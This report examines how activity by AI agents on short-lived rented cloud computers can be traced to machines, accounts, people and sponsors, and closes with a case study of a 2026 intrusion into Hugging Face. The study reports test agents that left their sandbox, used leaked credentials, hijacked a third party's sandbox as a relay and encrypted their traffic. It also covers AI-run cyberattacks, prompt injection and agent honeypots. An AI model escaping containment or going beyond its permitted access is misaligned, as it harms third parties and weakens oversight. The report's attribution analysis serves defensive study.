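# Attribution and accountability for AI agents run on short-lived cloud computers

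## Who stands behind an agent that runs on rented, short-lived computers?

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, each generated by a language model and carried out by ordinary software. Many agents run on computers that their users rent by the second and delete when the job ends. If such an agent breaks into someone's system, or accidentally overloads it, the system's owner usually has only an internet address and a list of requests as evidence, and the computer at that address may already be gone. Attribution means linking the activity to a machine, an account, a person or a sponsoring organisation. Accountability means that somebody has to answer for it. Both depend on several companies that each hold part of the information.

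### How an agent acts

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products and includes only systems that work with little supervision, break a broad goal into parts, change things in their surroundings and handle loosely worded tasks. In practice, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own. A tool call is a request to run a command, open a web page or use other software.

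The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a program around the model, the harness, carries out the model's commands in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it over the internet to the model vendor, the company that runs the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, sometimes hundreds of times for one request.

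So the agent acts mostly on a computer that the vendor does not control, though a few tools, such as OpenAI's web search, run on the vendor's servers. The vendor still learns a good deal about what the agent does. Codex, for example, resends the full history with each request, so OpenAI receives the text of commands and their results, whether or not it stores them. But the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its task) can change the address to which the harness sends its prompts. The operator can choose another vendor, or can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, on its own hardware, in which case no vendor is involved.

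### The computer underneath

Codex can run on a laptop, but operators often rent instances for bulk work or for running code that nobody has checked. These instances are virtual machines, containers or sandboxes that a customer can create and delete at will.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own operating system, and it runs until the customer stops it. According to *How instance termination works*, in the manual for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, terminating (deleting) the machine erases its memory and local disk, and by default the system disk too. Extra data disks attached at launch are kept by default if the customer used the web console, but deleted if the customer used the command line. Automated jobs rarely use the web console, so they are likely to get the default that deletes the disks. AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*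 specifies that every block of the local disk is cryptographically erased, which makes the old contents unreadable.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the core of the host's operating system. It starts faster than a virtual machine but isolates the program less well. Docker's *Persisting container data* explains that changes to a container's files are lost when the container is deleted, unless the customer has set up a storage volume outside it to keep them.

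With a serverless function, the customer supplies only code, and the cloud provider chooses where to run it whenever a request arrives. By default, AWS lets each call run for up to 15 minutes. Temporary files last as long as the function's environment, and AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* notes that one environment may serve several calls, so traces of an earlier call can remain during a later one.

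A code sandbox is any of these used to isolate untrusted code. AWS sells one built from "microVMs", slimmed-down virtual machines that run for up to eight hours and keep their memory and disk through a pause. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's in-house system, which offers function calls, containers, microVMs and full virtual machines through one interface. Its containers run inside virtual machines, which run on physical servers, so the same action can be correctly attributed to a container, a virtual machine or a physical server.

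Short-lived computers are routine in the cloud, so using one is not a sign of concealment. In the Google production environment that *LAVA* (2024) describes, 88% of virtual machines lived for less than an hour, although the longer-lived ones used 98% of the resources. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) found that 60% of containers run by the security company's customers last a minute or less. AI developers are especially heavy users of short-lived computers, because an agent in training practises repeatedly, each time in a fresh environment. One unit of DeepSeek's system serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. Half of its containers last no more than 17.4 minutes and half of its microVMs no more than 15.5, while one in a hundred of each runs for over three hours. *Sandman* (2026) also reports millions of sandboxes on another training service.

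Timers often delete these machines automatically. Huang and colleagues give a sample request with an idle timeout of 300 seconds, which keeps abandoned sessions from tying up hardware. Most cloud customers have machines that disappear, so a missing machine is not in itself a sign of guilt.

### One job, six parties

For example, a furniture retailer, the operator, wants its competitors' prices every morning. The freelance developer who built the agent still pays for it through cloud and model accounts in their own name, which makes them the account holder. The freelancer rents sandboxes from a small reseller, which rents virtual machines from a large cloud provider. At six o'clock, a script creates a sandbox. The harness inside it sends prompts to a model vendor, gets back requests to open pages on a competitor's website, and opens them. Twelve minutes later, the harness saves a price list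 to the retailer's storage and the script deletes the sandbox.

| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the retailer) | The task, the price list, any trace the harness saved | Which machine or address did the work |
| Account holder (the freelancer) | Bills and usage totals | What the retailer asked for that morning |
| Reseller | The freelancer's account; when the sandbox started and stopped | The retailer |
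| Cloud provider | The reseller's account; hardware and hours used | The freelancer; the code and data inside |
| Model vendor | Prompts, replies and times, under the freelancer's account | The sandbox and its traffic to the website |
| Affected service (the competitor's website) | The requests, their timing, the address they came from | Everyone above |

Even the operator may know little about what its agent does. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit, for 12 of the 30 products in their index. A retailer using one of these products may not know that its agent opened the same page forty thousand times.

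In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) list what cloud providers collect: names, billing addresses, card details, the internet addresses customers connect from, the hardware they request and the hours they use it. Customers can fake much of the personal information, but the hardware and hours are very hard to falsify because the provider measures them itself. Providers normally cannot see what runs on the machine, sometimes by design. AWS, for example, states that its current servers give its staff no way to read a customer's memory or encrypted disks. A provider can therefore be quite sure that a customer ran a certain machine at a certain time and still be wrong about who that customer is.

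The model vendor sees almost the opposite. In the scheme set out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the vendor holds the text of each exchange with a time, a session number and an account, and knows nothing about the agent's surroundings beyond what that text contains. The operator can also rewrite material before sending it. Resale makes the operator harder to identify here too. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets its customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models, and the account OpenAI sees would ordinarily be HubSpot's.

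The website has the least information about who is behind an agent. Only 7 of the 30 products in the index publish a stable name and address range that sites can use to recognise them, and 6 present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so that a site can check where they came from. Someone who builds an agent to do harm has even less reason to label it than the known companies that sell these products.

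My furniture example also has the harness running in the sandbox, but it can run elsewhere. At DeepSeek, the training code runs on separate servers, and the sandboxes only execute the commands it passes on. An affected service would then trace the traffic to a machine that never contacted a model.

Chocron and colleagues think that investigators can already piece such a chain together for a single incident, using company records, payment trails and legal process. They think handling many incidents is harder because each needs its own inquiry across several organisations. Tracing a single incident seems feasible for the price-checking job, where everybody has kept records and nobody is hiding, but it is more doubtful when an account is in a false name or a company in the middle will not answer. More companies can also be involved. The sandbox service in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)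 draws its capacity from several locations and providers, so traffic from one training job may leave from addresses that belong to different firms.

### Four levels of attribution

"Who did this?" can mean several different questions. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine, the person who started the intrusion, and the party ultimately responsible, and uses an invented story to show how loosely connected the three can be.

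Suppose someone takes over a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Investigators trace the traffic to a computer in Arkansas, and the internet company there identifies the subscriber as Karen, aged 84. Both findings are correct, but Karen did nothing. George, in Greece, had broken into her computer and used it as a relay host, a third party's machine through which an intruder passes traffic. If investigators get as far as George, they find a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head is friends with an officer of Russia's security service. Lin argues that a case exists for holding the group, Russia, China or George alone responsible, and that no amount of technical evidence can settle which is right.

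Lin treats the subscriber lookup as part of finding the machine. For rented computers it needs a level of its own, because only the provider's records connect an instance to a customer. That gives four:

- the machine, meaning the instance that sent the traffic and any relay hosts in between;
- the account in whose name somebody rented the instance or the model;
- the person who set the agent its task and started it, since nobody presses the keys;
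- the sponsor, the organisation on whose behalf that person acted.

An investigator who traces the price-checking job only as far as the account will blame the freelancer. Attackers who use stolen credentials deliberately create the same gap between the account holder and whoever is responsible. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident in which the police know that John Doe's car hit the pedestrian but not who was driving.

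In DeepSeek's system, an agent can have an identity that lets it create projects and pass on part of its computing quota, under the same rules as a human user. The record of who created an instance may therefore correctly name an agent, and someone then has to trace the permissions back to a person.

Work on AI weapons divides attribution in a similar way. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that a finding on one does not entail a finding on another. Evidence at one level can still give clues about the others, and investigators need not work through the levels in order. Lin recounts that in 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed a long espionage campaign to a unit of the Chinese army with high confidence, while remaining unsure of the hackers' real names.

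Authors can mean different levels by "attribution." Chocron and colleagues define agent attribution as finding the operator, but their method identifies only a session and an account. Identifying the operator from the account is left to legal process.

### From attribution to accountability

Attribution is a finding of fact, at least as far as identifying the person behind the agent. Accountability also requires a duty that somebody broke, a forum such as a court or regulator that can hear the complaint, and a remedy that the forum can order. If the price-checking agent knocks the competitor's website offline and every company in the chain opens its records, the competitor will know that the retailer's agent did it. But whether the retailer has to pay depends on whether it owed the competitor a duty of care in how fast its agent sent requests, and on whether a court with jurisdiction over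 the retailer will take the case. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* treats the institutional side as a separate problem: who receives the evidence, under what authority and by what deadline.

The duty could also fall on someone else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses but does not settle whether responsibility for a harmful act lies with the agent that carried it out, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer, or the model's provider.

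A legal presumption can partly make up for missing facts. Lin gives the example of a warship that fires on another country's vessel in peacetime. Because states are responsible for their armed forces, the ship's government must show that the captain acted alone, and the victim does not have to prove who gave the order. Lin finds it unclear how far such conventions apply to computers, which don't display a nationality as warships do.

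### Three kinds of case

A malicious operator intends the harm the agent causes. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Such a person has good reason to use false names, stolen accounts and relay hosts, which make attribution harder at each level.

The careless operator has a legitimate goal but sets the agent up badly. Examples are the retailer whose price checks overwhelm a website and a company in Chocron and colleagues' paper whose agent, told to reduce cancellations, harasses customers. The names on the accounts are probably real, but the victim has no quick way to reach the operator, who often does not know that anything has gone wrong.

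Another case is a developer whose agent leaves its assigned task. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chocron and colleagues group such cases with carelessness as unintentional harm, but they deserve separate treatment because the same developer may run the model, own the account and hold the logs. It can be easy for the company to identify the agent as its own if someone there notices, but the victim may see what looks like a skilled and deliberate attack.

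An agent can do harm that its operator did not intend. For example, a web page can contain hidden instructions that make a visiting agent copy out private data. Tracing the agent's account leads to the operator, but the malicious party is whoever wrote the page, and that person may never have rented a computer or called a model.

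## What evidence survives after the computer has been deleted?

Deleting an instance destroys most of the evidence of what an agent did on it, but leaves the cloud provider's record of who rented it. An investigator can therefore often trace a line in a victim's log to a customer account after the instance is gone. The trace fails if somebody misreads a timestamp, if a record expires before anyone requests it, or if the account turns out to belong to another victim.

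### From a log line to an account

Suppose the retailer's price-checking agent knocks the competitor's website offline, and the site's owner wants to know who sent it. The web server's log records the time of each request and the network address it came from. The owner holds this log and decides how long to keep it. Many servers delete entries after a few weeks to save space. That matters little for a crash, which people notice right away, but a theft may go unnoticed until the entries are gone. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, espionage that goes on for years is forcing organisations to rethink how long they keep such data.

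Public registries list the company behind each block of addresses, so the owner can usually find the cloud provider within minutes. If the address belongs to a relay host, though, the trace can lead to the wrong place even when every later step is accurate. Some cloud services also send many customers' traffic through one shared address. The provider then tells the connections apart by port number, a label each connection carries, but many web servers don't log it.

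The provider's address history shows which instance held the address and when. The provider will normally release this record only under legal process. When a customer deletes an instance, its address usually goes back into a pool and another customer may get it minutes later, so the provider needs a precise time as well as the address to identify the instance. Each provider decides how long to keep the history, within any legal limits.

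The history gives the instance's identifier, which leads to the creation request, the command that told the provider to start the machine. Providers log these commands outside the customer's instance, so the entry remains after the machine is deleted, and the deletion is logged with its time. AWS lets customers look back over the last 90 days of these entries by default, and Google Cloud keeps its equivalent for 400 days. Customers can export copies to keep them longer, but an intruder with enough access can delete the copies. *NIST Cloud Computing Forensic Reference Architecture* (Herman, Iorga and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency, suggests checking log files against digitally signed digests, short codes that no longer match if someone has altered the file. This check can reveal tampering, but it can't restore lost entries.

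The creation request also includes the credential that authorised it, such as a key or token, and each credential belongs to an account. If the credential was stolen, an accurate log can point to the wrong party. In April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token for GitHub, a site that hosts code, to create powerful machines with graphics processors at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's report on Google's research, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The provider's creation and billing records for those machines would lead to the victim. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes a related kind of theft, in which intruders break into a software supplier and use keys stolen there to get into its customers' systems.

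Even when the account holder is genuine, the log may not show who gave the command. Automated jobs use keys stored in scripts, and several employees may share the same key. A program can also take on a "role", a bundle of permissions with its own short-lived key, and then use that role to take on another. The log entry for the new machine may include only the last role. The investigator then has to work back through the entries for each switch, which are sometimes in different accounts.

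Billing and sign-up records come last. Providers tend to keep billing records for years for tax and accounting. If the customer gave a false name or used a stolen card, the IP addresses they signed in from can still help. The investigator can take each address, with the time it was used, to the company that supplied it and start again from there. In the price-checking job, the first pass leads only to the reseller, so the investigator has to repeat the work with the reseller's records, if the reseller kept any.

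### A clock that runs 90 seconds fast

Short-lived instances cause the most trouble when an investigator looks up who held an address, because the lookup depends on the victim's clock. Suppose tenant A, a cloud customer, holds an address from 10:00:00 to 10:07:00, and tenant B holds it from 10:07:30 to 10:20:00. A attacks at 10:06:30, but the victim's clock is 90 seconds fast, so the victim's log records the attack at 10:08:00. When the investigator asks the provider who had the address at 10:08:00, the provider correctly answers that it was B, even though the attack came from A.

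| If the victim's clock was fast by | The attack really happened at | Who held the address |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 10:07:30 to 10:08:00 | Tenant B |
| Between 30 and 60 seconds | 10:07:00 to 10:07:30 | Nobody |
| Between 1 and 8 minutes | 10:00:00 to 10:07:00 | Tenant A |

The investigator needs a fairly good estimate of the clock's error. The true time is only 30 seconds before A gave up the address, so an estimate of 50 seconds instead of 90 would point to nobody, and an estimate of 20 seconds would point to B. Checking the clock a week later may not help, because most computers correct their clocks over the network and the error may be gone. It is better to find an event that the victim and somebody with a reliable clock both recorded, such as a card payment. Steady traffic in the log from the address between 10:07:00 and 10:07:30, when nobody held it, would also show that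 one of the clocks is wrong.

An error of 90 seconds would hardly ever matter on a server that one customer rents for a year, but it matters a good deal when A holds the address for only seven minutes. If A attacks at a random moment in that time, an investigator relying on the uncorrected log has a one-in-seven chance of identifying B and a further one-in-fourteen chance of identifying nobody. The investigator can instead ask for every customer who held the address within five minutes of the logged time, but the answer will include B, who did nothing, as well as A.

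### What goes with the machine

| Evidence | What deletion does to it | Where a copy may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory: running processes, open connections, keys in use | Destroys it | A snapshot, if somebody took one while the machine ran |
| Local disk: temporary files, command history | Destroys it or makes it unreadable | A separate disk or storage volume that the customer kept |
| The harness's record of prompts and commands | Destroys it if the harness saved it only on the instance | The operator's own storage; the model vendor's logs |
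| Creation and deletion requests, address history, billing | Nothing | The provider, until the records expire |
| Requests, altered files and anything else the agent left behind | Nothing | The victim |

The surviving records show who rented a machine much better than they show what the operator told the agent to do. Forty thousand requests from the freelancer's sandbox could come from a careless operator's badly written loop or a malicious operator's attempt to take the competitor offline. The text of the task would probably show which, but it was in the sandbox's memory and was lost when the sandbox was deleted.

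Memory can be copied only while the machine is running. If a sandbox runs for twelve minutes, the victim would have to notice the attack, find the provider and persuade it to act within that time. This rarely seems realistic unless the operator or the provider has arranged beforehand to save the data automatically. NIST (2024) calls this preparation forensic readiness, which means dealing with known obstacles in advance so that an organisation can collect evidence quickly and cheaply.

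NIST's working group has identified 62 such obstacles, which Herman and colleagues sort into nine categories. Several closely match the steps above. The data collection category includes capturing volatile data and recovering deleted data from shared systems, and the analysis category includes synchronising timestamps. "Role management" covers the difficulty of linking a cloud credential to the physical person using it, and the ease of inventing an identity online. The legal category includes issuing a subpoena without knowing where the data is physically stored, and depending on the cloud provider's cooperation and competence. The training category includes the possibility that a provider's record-keeping staff may know little about evidence.

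The reference architecture is a large table. Its rows are 347 functions that a cloud system might perform, taken from a catalogue by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and its columns are the 62 obstacles. For each pair, the working group recorded whether removing the obstacle would make the function easier to investigate. To keep the table usable, the group mostly paired technical obstacles with technical functions and left out very broad obstacles. Lack of training, for example, affects nearly every function, so marking it throughout the table would not help a system's designer.

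This helps an organisation preparing its own cloud systems. It helps much less with a stranger's sandbox, because the person under investigation would have to prepare it. A yes in the table also doesn't show how often or how badly an obstacle hinders real investigations. The list is older than the agents. NIST published it in August 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Cloud Computing Forensic Readiness Guidebook*. Most of it still applies, because it concerns rented computers and not what runs on them. Herman and colleagues also warn that making a system easier to investigate can make it slower, more expensive or less private.

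### Can a score capture the loss?

Weinberg (2026), in *CLOUDBURST*, tries to put a number on how much attribution suffers when infrastructure is short-lived. The proposal concerns decoys that a company plants in its own cloud accounts, such as a link to a fake file or a role that nobody has any reason to use. A thief who uses one sets off a signal, known as a callback, which carries an address and other details. Each callback gets an attribution score between 0 and 1:

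$$\text{score} = 0.35\,C\,(1-E) + 0.25\,I + 0.25\,(1-E)\,I + 0.15\,M$$

C is the quality of the information in the callback, which drops if the thief hides behind relay hosts. I is the share of the identity details that the provider's log captured, and M is a bonus for matching evidence from several clouds. E is the penalty for short-lived infrastructure:

$$E = 1 - e^{-\delta\,(t + 2r + 3s)}$$

Here t is the number of hours since the company deployed the decoy, r is the number of container restarts, and s is the number of times the system automatically added or removed capacity. Weinberg's examples imply a decay rate δ of about 0.05. After one hour with no restarts or capacity changes, the penalty is 0.049. After 24 hours with five restarts and three capacity changes, it is 0.884.

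In a simulation of 21 decoys and 205 callbacks, scores for all six kinds of decoy fall from about 0.79 to about 0.2 over 48 hours. This is the study's main result, but it follows from the scoring formula, which applies a penalty that grows with time. With δ at 0.05, the penalty reaches 0.91 after 48 hours even if nothing has restarted. Weinberg's best example, a callback from an unused role, scores 0.896 with a penalty of 0.02. Raising only the penalty, to 0.91, lowers that score to 0.38, although no record has gone missing. The significance tests on the fall confirm only that the simulation applied the penalty.

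The smooth curve also misrepresents how cloud evidence disappears. Memory is lost all at once when the customer deletes the machine. A log entry stays intact until its retention period ends and is then deleted. Because Weinberg counts time from the decoy's deployment, a decoy left untouched for two days gets a low score on its first callback, even if the provider logged every detail of that callback a second ago.

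The simulation did not do well at identifying attackers either. With ten candidates, the highest probability any setup reached was about 0.52, well above the 0.1 of a blind guess but far below Weinberg's threshold of 0.85 for a confident attribution. Weinberg reports this as a null result. It is hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that reaching 0.85 took fewer than five callbacks on average for every kind of decoy.

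*CLOUDBURST* therefore doesn't establish how fast attribution decays, and its 48-hour figure shouldn't be quoted as a measurement. Its design advice seems sound even without the score. Weinberg recommends the unused role above all, because any use of it makes the provider log the identity, address and action in records that outlast the machines involved.

### What changes when an agent does the work

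Investigators trace an address to an account in the same way for an agent as for a human intruder, but an agent can leave far more addresses to trace. An agent that runs on a hundred instances and replaces each one every ten minutes would use up to 3,600 combinations of address and time in six hours. If one account created all the instances, the provider can link them with a single search of its creation log. If the operator spread them over several providers, each provider sees only a fraction of the activity and may see nothing that looks alarming. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say that attackers already split their work across models and systems. The researchers expect that if this continues, no single observer will have enough data to detect such attacks reliably.

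Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of cooperating agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic left from the victim's own addresses, so tracing it would have led to the victim. Mandiant's investigators attributed the campaign to a suspected financially motivated actor, which suggests a motive but does not yet identify the attacker.

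The other case is a ransomware attack described in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* by Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker got in through a publicly reachable programming interface. Agents then mapped the internal network, searched the victim's code for passwords and keys, and used those to take control of the system that stored its most sensitive credentials. Next, they used the victim's AI services to carry out the attack, which hid some of the traffic and left the victim with the bill. The attack took less than ten hours and used more than 50 techniques. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks.

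A person directed both attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack used against a real target. The November issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems, so people may already be doing less of the work in such attacks.

Agents can also leave more behind than a human intruder would. Unit 42's investigators found structured text files that the agents had used to pass information to one another, along with scripts that looked machine-written. The attacker had also told the agents to leave the victim an 80-page audit of its security failings. Such files can show that an agent was at work and link one session to another, and those on the victim's systems remain after any rented machine is deleted. They are weaker evidence of who ran the agent. Unit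 42 doesn't name the attacker, and it learned which kinds of AI tools were involved partly from what the attacker said during the ransom negotiations. An intruder could also delete such files, or plant them to mislead investigators.

### Habits as evidence

Investigators can sometimes identify an attacker without account records by recognising the attacker's habits. Security analysts keep profiles of the techniques that known hacking groups favour, and compare new attacks with those profiles. If many people use the same model for hacking, their attacks may show the model's habits instead of their own.

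In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, profiles of five well-known state-backed groups from Russia, China and North Korea and had it imitate them. They ran 20 simulated attacks on two practice networks, each with an AI defender. Every attack began with scanning for machines, identifying the services they ran, and guessing passwords. Clear differences between the imitated groups appeared only after these steps, in the ten attacks on the less protected network, where the agents got further. In eight of those ten, the agents took over the defender's own software for managing its computers and issued commands through it, although none of the profiles included instructions to do so.

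In the same ten attacks, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used also appear in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model can now pass for a state-backed group. This goes further than their results, because they compared lists of techniques and did not ask analysts which group was responsible. Many techniques appear in several groups' profiles, so an agent imitating one group might match another nearly as well. The agents also wrote no custom malware and used no encrypted control channels, and analysts look at both. Balassone and colleagues also say that the agents' behaviour was too generic to resemble the assigned groups closely.

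The more modest finding, that an agent's opening moves reveal more about its model and tools than about its operator, is easier to accept. The five imitations acted alike partly because the experiment gave them the same tools and starting point. But real attackers are also starting to share tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar ready-made agent frameworks built for security testing. As these frameworks spread, investigators will probably have to rely less on habits and more on account records, which short-lived cloud computers make harder to match.

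### Decoys that catch agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose building honeypots specifically for AI agents. Their main example comes from Palisade Research, a safety group that modified a common decoy login server. Palisade hid instructions to run an odd command in the text shown to visitors. Conventional attack software ignores such text and people are unlikely to obey it, but a language model may. Palisade also had the server measure how quickly each visitor replied, since agents respond much faster than people type.

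By early 2026 the decoy had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen, or about one in 1.5 million, looked like possible AI agents, and three of these passed both tests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues take this as a sign that autonomous hacking agents existed but were not yet a significant threat. The evidence for that is weak, as they partly acknowledge. The decoy saw only a small part of the world's attack traffic, mostly opportunistic scanning, and could detect only fully autonomous agents. An intruder targeting a particular company, like the one in Unit 42's case, has little reason to visit a random login server. The count also predates the intrusions that Google reported in September. It shows that the technique can work, but it is not a reliable estimate of how common such attacks are now.

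A defender who runs a honeypot controls its clock and can choose to log the port number, which removes two of the weak points in the address lookup. A honeypot can also raise the alarm early. In one of Balassone and colleagues' simulations, the attacking agent took over the network's central accounts in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. A honeypot inside that network might have caught the agent while the machine it ran on still existed, and a provider that acted quickly could then have saved the machine's memory.

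Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a decoy might trick an agent into revealing its standing instructions, and so its operator's aims. They also suggest that the style of the agent's text might identify the model, but note that nobody has demonstrated this inside a honeypot and that the text may be too short or too altered. Either result would help establish what the operator wanted, but the investigator would still need the provider's records to identify the account holder.

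Decoys could be most useful to developers who test agents themselves. A developer can place fake credentials, or files that look like a model's parameters, where no agent has a reason to go. An agent that touches them has left its task and sets off the developer's own alarm. When the alarm goes off, the developer still has the logs and may still have the running machine.

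## How was the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face traced to OpenAI?

OpenAI itself connected the intrusion to its agents, partly by luck. Nobody traced it to OpenAI through the addresses and accounts in Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had collected and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because an intruder had taken them. Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same agents without knowing it.

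### Two separate investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face believed that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, through many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". It did not know who ran the agents or which model they used, which could have been a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It guessed that the agents ran on a harness made for security research. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

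The agents were being tested at OpenAI on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got onto the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

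On 17 July, four days after its agents had left Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer. It was worried and wanted to know whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data there.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. An alert on 27 June had also been traced to agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff let that test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This time the responders began stopping the test runs within six hours. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face and had little reason to, because the alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure.

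On 20 July, the responders found the Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible. Willison (2026) gives the same sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, but took it from an OpenAI talk at a security conference, so it is not independent confirmation.

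### How strong was the match?

Two investigations will not find the same credential by chance, because credentials are long and practically unguessable, but they can find it by different routes. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too. If the two matching credentials had also been public, someone else might have found them before OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI said only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.

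The storage account has a similar weakness as evidence, because somebody else could have used the same login. The account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents had found the login in a public archive of leaked text. But a second intruder would have had to use the same account in the same week while attacking the same company, which is hard to believe.

Only the hostname pointed to OpenAI by name. It belonged to a server that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines, and the agents had used that server to reach the internet. But an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have sent traffic through the same server, as George in Lin's story worked through Karen's computer.

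OpenAI's internal records, which contain the agents' commands and written reasoning, established that the intrusion came from agents in tests that OpenAI itself had started. The clues that the companies exchanged on 20 July were enough to show that they were dealing with the same activity, but identifying the responsible party required records that only OpenAI, as the operator, had.

### The logs on the relay host

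Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the intrusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* on 27 July 2026. The agents had first taken over a sandbox that a third party rented from Modal, a cloud company. They used it as a relay and base for the whole campaign instead of attacking directly from OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion.

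The investigators worked out which commands the log entries represented and which entries were answers submitted to a test, then matched them against Hugging Face's server records. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and the investigators deciphered most of it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents averaged one action every 22 seconds, and most of the actions achieved nothing.

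Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which avoided the problem and kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The investigators used the model to do in hours what would normally have taken days.

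So much evidence survived because the campaign lasted much longer than the sandboxes did. According to Hugging Face, each sandbox started from scratch, and the agents rebuilt their tools each time and carried on. To do that, they had to keep tools, notes and results somewhere more permanent, and they used the relay host, the storage account and public pages on Hugging Face. Even if an operator deletes every computer after ten minutes, a job that takes days needs storage that lasts for days, and investigators can look for that storage.

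Some of this material was in two public repositories where the agents were leaving files. The security company HiddenLayer found the repositories during routine monitoring, according to its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*. The company catalogued 547 items and retrieved 510, including stolen files, the source code of the agents' tools and the output of their commands.

The reconstruction relies on logs from the relay host, where the agents had administrator rights and could have changed or deleted logs before Hugging Face recovered them. Matching the recovered logs against Hugging Face's own records is a good check on the actions that reached Hugging Face, but it does little to verify what the agents did elsewhere. Since Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs, the figure of 17,600 is best read as a minimum.

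### An accurate record of the wrong customer

If Hugging Face had given Modal the relay host's address and asked who was renting the machine, Modal could have correctly named a customer who had done nothing to Hugging Face. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the sandbox was part of the customer's own application, which was built to run code submitted by anyone on the internet. The customer had put it online without a login. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the flaw was in the customer's code and that nobody had broken into Modal's platform (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

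If Modal had checked identity more strictly, for example by inspecting the customer's passport, an investigator would have been more confident in the name but just as wrong about the culprit. The customer would have looked like a plausible suspect because the application served CyberGym, another benchmark of hacking ability, a connection that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported. An investigator who traced attack code to an account that existed to run such code might well have stopped there.

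The same thing would have happened with the other accounts the agents used.

| What the agents used | What they used it for | Whom a perfect identity check would name |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox application on Modal | Relay host and base | The customer who left it open |
| An account at Organization 1 | Storing tools and stolen credentials | The user whose login had leaked |
| User accounts at Hugging Face | Uploading the files that started the intrusion | The users whose credentials were exposed |
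| OpenAI's own test machines | Running the agents | OpenAI |

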